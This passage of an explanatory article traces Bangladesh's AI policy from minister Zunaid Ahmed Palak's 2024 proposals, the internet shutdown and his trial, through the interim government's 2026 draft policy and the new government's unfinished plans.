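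The cyclone photograph is better supported. Cyclone Remal struck Bangladesh on 26 May 2024, three days before Palak's speech. On 28 May the Bangladeshi fact-checkers Rumor Scanner reported that a widely shared image of a woman sleeping in mud with a child was AI-generated. CIMPLE Explorer (2024), a database of fact-checks, records the caption, which said the picture was taken the day before in Char Fasson, on the southern coast. ITU's account of the speech does not describe the photograph Palak meant, but the timing makes this one a strong candidate.

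AI was only a small part of the false material about Remal, however. In *Old videos circulated as scenes of Cyclone Remal*, a study for the fact-checking organisation Dismislab, Abrar traced a Facebook reel of seven disaster clips and found that all of them were old. Three showed floods in India in 2023, two showed an earlier cyclone, Mocha, and the others had circulated with earlier floods and storms abroad. Making the reel took only old footage and a false caption, so a law limited to deepfakes would not have covered it, even though it could frighten people in the path of a storm as badly as the woman in the mud.

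## What became of the policies he announced, July 2024 to 2026

In mid-July 2024, about a week after the Unesco consultation, the government shut down the internet across Bangladesh. Students were leading mass protests, at first over job quotas and soon against the government. Palak was by then responsible for telecommunications as well as computing, so he had to explain the shutdown.

Palak blamed the internet outage on fires started by "miscreants" and denied that the government was involved. That explanation turned out to be false. An association of mobile phone users said that the data centre in Khaja Tower, in Dhaka, was undamaged. After broadband returned on 23 July, Palak's office restricted Facebook and TikTok, while he stayed active on both.

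He said he was pressing the social media companies to prevent rumours. He said they should answer for false information, blamed them for many of the deaths in the protests, and repeatedly told Facebook and TikTok to remove posts. But some of the posts he objected to were not rumours. At a meeting with representatives of Meta, which owns Facebook, he asked why the company had not blocked a post by Tarique Rahman, an opposition leader with criminal convictions, that called the law enforcement agencies "Sheikh Hasina's killer forces". This was a political accusation, and the UN human rights office later found that those agencies had used lethal force against protesters on Hasina's direct orders.

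Palak apologised to the nation on 2 August at his home in Natore. According to Banglanews24's *ICT state minister Palak apologises publicly* (2024), he took responsibility for his "failure to ensure uninterrupted internet connection" and for not stopping rumours on social media. This apology did not amount to an admission that the government had turned the internet off.

A false report of a killing can start a riot, so preventing rumours is a reasonable aim. But a shutdown also stops people from correcting rumours, and the minister who wanted false posts removed was himself giving a false account of the shutdown. Under a vague deepfake law, an official in his position could have ordered platforms to delete a genuine video of police shooting at students.

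Article 19 (2025) made a similar argument, blaming the shutdowns on the former government's policy of centralising control over communications, which let officials press internet providers to intercept data and censor content. It also noted that the government repealed a much-abused section of a 2006 law when it passed the Digital Security Act in 2018, but put the same repressive restrictions into the new Act and kept several of them in the Cyber Security Act of 2023. Article 19 made these points in objecting to a draft by the interim government that replaced Hasina's. The draft would have let the head of a cybersecurity agency ask for the blocking of anything he considered a "cybersecurity risk", without a judge's approval.

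In December 2025, the interim government approved a telecommunications ordinance with a ban on internet shutdowns. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on Digital Policy Reforms in Bangladesh* describes the ban as the ordinance's only clear improvement, but relies on limited press reports because the government had not released the final text.

### Palak's detention and trial

Hasina's government fell on 5 August 2024. The next day, immigration officers detained Palak at Dhaka airport as he tried to fly to New Delhi, and police arrested him in mid-August. He has been in custody since.

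The International Crimes Tribunal, a Bangladeshi court, is hearing the case about the shutdown. On 21 January 2026 its judges framed three charges of crimes against humanity against Palak and Sajeeb Wazed Joy, Hasina's son and former ICT adviser. BSS's *ICT indicts Joy, Palak for facilitating crimes via internet shutdown* (2026) gives the prosecution's account (the "ICT" in the headline is the tribunal). Prosecutors allege that Palak, on Joy's instructions, slowed mobile internet and then cut it off to make it easier to detain, torture and kill protesters. They also allege that he misled the public about the cause and blocked social media to keep news of the killings from reaching other countries.

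Palak told a court in April 2025 that he had no part in the killings. His lawyer opposed the tribunal's charges, but the judges refused to discharge him, as the Daily Observer's *Trial against Joy, Palak begins, discharge pleas rejected* (2026) reported. On 13 September 2026 the ninth prosecution witness, a former student organiser, testified that Palak had carried out the blackout on Hasina's orders and under Joy's supervision, according to Manab Zamin's *কাঠগড়ায় দাঁড়িয়ে পলকের ৩ আর্জি* (2026). No verdict had been reported by early December.

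Bergman (2026), in *When the ICT turns against its early supporters*, describes the tribunal as charging "the absent, the questioning and the outspoken", including people who had supported its creation. That is a reason for caution about its eventual verdict, but Palak's false explanation of the shutdown is on record whatever the judges decide.

He faces other cases. The Anti-Corruption Commission accuses him of holding 87.35 million taka in assets that his known income cannot explain, and of laundering money through 25 bank accounts. The commission missed its 28 September 2026 deadline for an investigation report, and the court gave it until 23 November, according to bdnews24.com's *Former ICT state minister Palak says, 'Rusty handcuffs have bloodied his hands'* (2026). His lawyer said Palak had been denied justice. In October he appeared in the dock in an attempted-murder case from the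 2024 protests, according to bdnews24.com's *কাঠগড়ায় ১৮ মিনিট* (2026). Anisul Huq, who had set the timetable for the AI law, was in the dock with him.

### The AI Act that never appeared

Huq had promised a draft of the AI Act by September 2024, but the government fell a month before that. Nobody seems to have published any text of the Act, and it is unclear whether officials had begun writing it.

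Two years later Bangladesh still had no such law. On 2 September 2026 the new law minister, Md. Asaduzzaman, said that the country had entered the age of AI but had not yet been able to propose a scheme to regulate it, according to Naya Diganta's *এআইয়ের অপব্যবহার যাতে না হয় সেদিকে খেয়াল রাখতে হবে*. He was mainly worried about the courts that day, and Manab Zamin reported that he warned judges that people could use AI to fabricate testimony and evidence.

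About a week later he called for an effective law against violence committed with digital tools and AI. Naya Diganta's *ডিজিটাল ও এআই-সহায়ক সহিংসতা প্রতিরোধে কার্যকর আইন প্রয়োজন* reports that the government was reviewing other countries' laws and experience. Huq and Palak had reached roughly the same stage in March 2024.

### Why the 2024 draft policy was dropped

The draft National AI Policy 2024 at least had a text, but the ministers behind it lost office before they could finalise it. Few people defended it afterwards. The Daily Star's *National AI Policy must address vulnerabilities of artificial intelligence* put the lack of attention down to the political situation and weak public interest, and found the draft less detailed than the rules in the European Union and China.

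The interim government, led by the economist Muhammad Yunus, wrote a new policy for 2026 to 2030 instead of finishing the old one. Its officials gave nearly opposite explanations. Faiz Ahmad Taiyeb, who oversaw the ministry, told Hasan that the earlier draft had been mainly about infrastructure, while the new one dealt with practical problems of delivering services. But the ICT Division said in a press release of 28 January 2026, printed in DigiBanglaTech's *Draft National AI Policy Released for Public Review and Feedback* (2026), that the earlier policy had been "largely service-oriented" and that the new one put foundations first.

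The ICT Division's other complaint, that the old policy was tied to the "Smart Bangladesh" political agenda, is more convincing. An interim government brought to power by an uprising against the Awami League was unlikely to adopt a document built around the party's slogan. Even so, Hasan reports that the new draft was aligned with Vision 2041, the fallen government's long-term plan.

### What the new draft kept and changed

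Much of Palak's case for adopting AI survived. The interim government also wanted AI in farming, health and public services, and used the same estimate that 5.38 million jobs were at risk. It planned to teach AI starting in grades 8 and 9, which Palak had been promising in some form since 2019.

The proposed regulation is far more specific. It sorts AI systems into prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk and low-risk groups. Anyone using a high-risk system, for example in policing or healthcare, would have to carry out an "algorithmic impact assessment", a study of whom the system might harm and how. Police who wanted to use a face-matching program would presumably have to find out how often it picked the wrong person. The regulation would also impose strict liability for high-risk AI, making users answerable for harm the system does even if they didn't intend it. The 2020 strategy had raised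 the question of who was responsible for such harm but had not settled it.

The interim government's new draft is narrower on deepfakes than Palak's proposal, which left the offence undefined. The draft would prohibit deepfakes intended to disrupt democracy or elections. That would exclude most jokes and probably the fake cyclone photograph that Palak seems to have had in mind in Geneva. Officials would still have to judge the maker's intent, and courts could not punish anyone until a law backed the ban. For other AI-made disinformation, and for abuse of women and children, the ICT Division pointed to the Cyber Security Ordinance of 2025.

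The two drafts differ most on surveillance. Palak's ICT Division had listed it among the areas where Bangladesh should adopt AI. The interim government proposed to ban mass surveillance and "social scoring", in which a state rates people by their behaviour. It also wanted an independent committee, set up by an act of Parliament, to audit AI systems for bias. The committee partly meets the objection that government agencies would have dominated the council in the 2024 draft, although it could only recommend suspending a system.

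Palak's wish for Bangladesh to have its own technology became a plan for a national Bengali language model. The government would buy graphics processors and host them at the National Data Center. An "AI Innovation Fund" would provide 2 to 2.5 billion taka through 2030, or around $20 million at most. That might pay for adapting an existing open model to Bengali, but not for building a rival to ChatGPT. The fund also had to support other research and commercial projects.

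### After the February 2026 election

The interim government intended to finish the national AI policy before it left office. DigiBanglaTech's *National AI Policy to Be Finalized Ahead of Election* (2025) reported that on 29 December 2025 the ICT secretary, Shish Haider Chowdhury, told journalists they would "definitely get it before the election". The ICT Division opened the draft for public comment on 28 January 2026, only 15 days before the vote.

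The Bangladesh Nationalist Party won by a landslide, and Tarique Rahman, whose Facebook post Palak had wanted Meta to block, became prime minister. His government took over the AI policy.

In July 2026 the minister responsible for ICT, Faqir Mahbub Anam, told a meeting in Shanghai that Bangladesh was still formulating a "human-centric" policy. The accompanying plans included guidelines for AI in the public sector, stronger data protection and AI centres of excellence around the country, according to a ministry press statement reported by the Financial Express (2026). Palak's ICT Division had proposed a single national centre. Anam also called for more international cooperation, as Palak had, but mostly to help developing countries get technology and skills. BSS's *Govt's launches two projects to tackle AI, deepfake threats* (2026) reports that the information minister told Parliament the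 same month that the government had launched two projects to counter these threats.

President Mirza Fakhrul Islam Alamgir, whose office is mainly ceremonial, gave the latest official account of the policy when he opened an AI business summit on 5 November. He said the government had "already begun work" on a values-based policy with risk-based regulation. That sounds like an earlier stage than the one the ICT secretary had described ten months before. The speech may have been loosely worded, but the government does not appear to have adopted a final policy by early December.

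The president's warning was similar to the one Palak gave in May 2024, but clearer. The Bangladesh Today's *President calls for making Bangladesh capable of AI adoption, innovation* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI must never "assume control over everything", or civilisation could face "an existential crisis". He also asked whether AI would add to unemployment among educated people, a question Palak had tended to avoid. None of the government's announced measures addresses a loss of control over AI.

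### Would the new policy be carried out?

Wasif (2026), in *Bangladesh's AI Moment*, says that "almost none" of the roadmaps in Bangladesh's detailed 2020 AI strategy materialised. He blames this partly on political disruption, but more on the lack of binding commitments from institutions.

He is probably right about which mattered more. The strategy's timetable ran from 2020–21 to 2024–25. The same party governed and Palak ran the ICT Division for the first four of those five years, so the uprising cannot explain why work due in 2021 did not happen. The pandemic may explain some of it, but ministries could also easily ignore a plan that did not bind them to a budget or a deadline.

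The law on data ethics and privacy that the strategy had scheduled for 2020–21 did come, about five years late, when the interim government issued a Personal Data Protection Ordinance in October 2025. Greenleaf and Al Razi, in *Bangladesh's unconventional data privacy Ordinance*, call it a major step, but note that the sections on complaints and offences did not come into force with the rest. Without them, a person whose records leaked would have had new rights but no way to complain under the ordinance.

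The 2026 draft only partly addresses Wasif's criticism. It includes annual reports, a compulsory review in 2028 and an expiry date in 2030, all of which would make failure harder to hide. But the agency meant to coordinate the policy was not yet operating when Wasif wrote in January, and the draft gives no date for setting it up. The oversight committee needed an act of Parliament, which nobody had drafted.

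Later assessments were not much more favourable. Policzer, Mohamed and Moriarity (2026), in *Governing AI-enabled service delivery in Bangladesh*, still found the regulatory environment "nascent" after the change of government. They recommended testing automated public services before and after launch, and buying only AI systems that work in Bengali and minority languages. Their study is not fully independent of Wasif's, since they wrote it in response to a question from BacharLorai, a non-profit he co-owns. But in July 2026 experts cited in Naya Diganta's *দেশ বদলাবে নাকি বাড়াবে নতুন ঝুঁকি* also said the country badly lacked the institutions and trained staff to carry out an AI policy.

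This shortage would also make strict rules harder on small companies. Md Ashraful Goni of Stony Brook University praised the draft's emphasis on rights, but told Hasan that compulsory assessments and centralised oversight could burden new firms and slow innovation if the state lacked technical capacity. A start-up could spend months on an impact assessment and then have to wait for a qualified official to review it.
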